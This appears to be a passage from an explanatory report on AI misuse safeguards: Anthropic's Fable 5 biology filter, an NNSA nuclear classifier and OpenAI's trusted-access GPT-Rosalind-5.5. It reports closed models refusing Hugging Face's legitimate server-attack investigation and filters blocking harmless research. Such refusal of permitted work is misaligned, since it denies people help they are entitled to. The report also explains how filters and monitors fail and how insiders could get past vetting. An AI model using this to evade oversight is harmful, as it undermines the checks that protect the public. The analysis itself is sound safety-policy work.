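In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defended the choice. It had judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution with advice from outside experts, listed more harmless uses, and retrained the filter. In its own tests, biology questions triggered the switch about 85% less often, and health and school questions should now mostly get through.

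Professional researchers gained much less. The filter still blocks many requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including ones about virology, toxicology and drug design, and the company does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filter also reads attached files and web search results, so material that the user never typed can trigger a block. The filter also affects chemistry questions, including some harmless ones about molecular properties in onepot-Bench 0.

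Filters also complicate independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a blocked question never reached Fable 5, and in Anthropic's own apps Opus answered it instead. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with another model's answers.

### A filter for nuclear questions

Nuclear weapons pose a special difficulty because a private company can't write good rules about information its staff may not see. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then prepared a list of signs that separate conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed them to share it with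 Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it in August 2025.

Anthropic and the NNSA also had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. They used invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts with no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

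Those three percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were concerning, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. That would matter a great deal in real use, where almost every nuclear conversation is innocent. At that rate, a class of 30 physics students asking ten questions each would set off about a dozen false alarms.

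The classifier did produce false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A model that summarises several flagged conversations together then correctly identified them as harmless. This extra step works for monitoring, where a delay does no harm, but it would be harder to use for blocking a reply while the user waits.

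Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was running on only part of Claude's traffic in August 2025. It caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. No outside group has published a test of it. The NNSA's list of warning signs presumably leaves out the most secret ones, because the agency had to make the list shareable.

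### Vetting the user instead of blocking the answer

A filter classifies the text of a request, but whether the request is harmless often depends on who is asking. Trusted access addresses this by checking customers before they can use the model. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its specialised life-sciences model.

Applicant organisations must show that they do legitimate research with public benefit, have a credible use for the model and can control who uses it. OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks on applicants outside government. Government bodies that work on biodefence and public health have a separate route. Approved customers must limit access to authorised staff who need the model, guard against misuse by insiders and remove people who no longer qualify.

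In return, the customer gets a model that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also doesn't apply the automatic filter that blocks answers in real time on its widely available models. The model still refuses malicious requests when answering would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI checks for misuse afterwards using classifiers, account signals and sometimes specialists, and can restrict or withdraw access.

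The looser refusals seem to extend beyond biology. In onepot-Bench 0, GPT-Rosalind refused 33% of requests about chemical warfare agents at high effort, compared with 97% for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues regard its low refusal rates as expected in a restricted model, but do not say which version they tested. Still, OpenAI's description of what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses mentions biological weapons and harmful hacking but not chemical weapons, a notable gap because OpenAI also designed the model for medicinal chemistry.

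### Is the trade worth making?

The best argument for trusted access is that a scientist's identity provides information that a filter cannot get from the question alone. A vaccine laboratory has to grow the pathogen it wants to protect against, so its questions look much like an attacker's. Refusals also hinder legitimate work. Hugging Face told CBS News that it had used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the attack on its own servers because advanced closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help. Researchers who are refused often enough will move to models that nobody monitors.

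Vetting also reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. The earlier comparison of novices and experts assumed that one person in a million would try to cause mass harm. At that rate, 100 million public users would include about 100 such people, and 10,000 vetted scientists would include an average of 0.01. Even if each vetted attacker were 100 times as likely to succeed with the model's help, the vetted group would add only a hundredth as much expected harm.

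The weak point of these invented numbers is the assumption that attackers are spread evenly. Someone who wants the less guarded model has a reason to join an approved organisation or steal an employee's password. OpenAI vets the organisation and relies on it to vet its staff, and an insider with scientific training is the kind of user who could repair a model's mistakes. Later monitoring may identify such a person, but they would keep the answers they had already received even if OpenAI withdrew the account. OpenAI also earns money from the customers it approves, and it doesn't state in its system card how many applicants it has rejected or how many accounts it has closed.

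Access rules also favour established institutions. A small laboratory, a university in a poor country or an independent researcher may have a good reason to use the model but lack the security systems that OpenAI requires.

There is a stronger case for loosening refusals for vetted users than for removing real-time blocking altogether. A filter that covers a narrow set of weapons-related requests adds about 1% to computing costs by Anthropic's figures, so expense is no longer a good reason to go without one. The remaining objection is false alarms, which would be more common among biologists than among the general public. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for approved professionals without removing them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a separate programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology abilities of its most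 capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Neither company has published the two figures that would settle the question: how often a narrow filter interrupts legitimate work by vetted scientists, and how often monitoring catches misuse that such a filter would have stopped.
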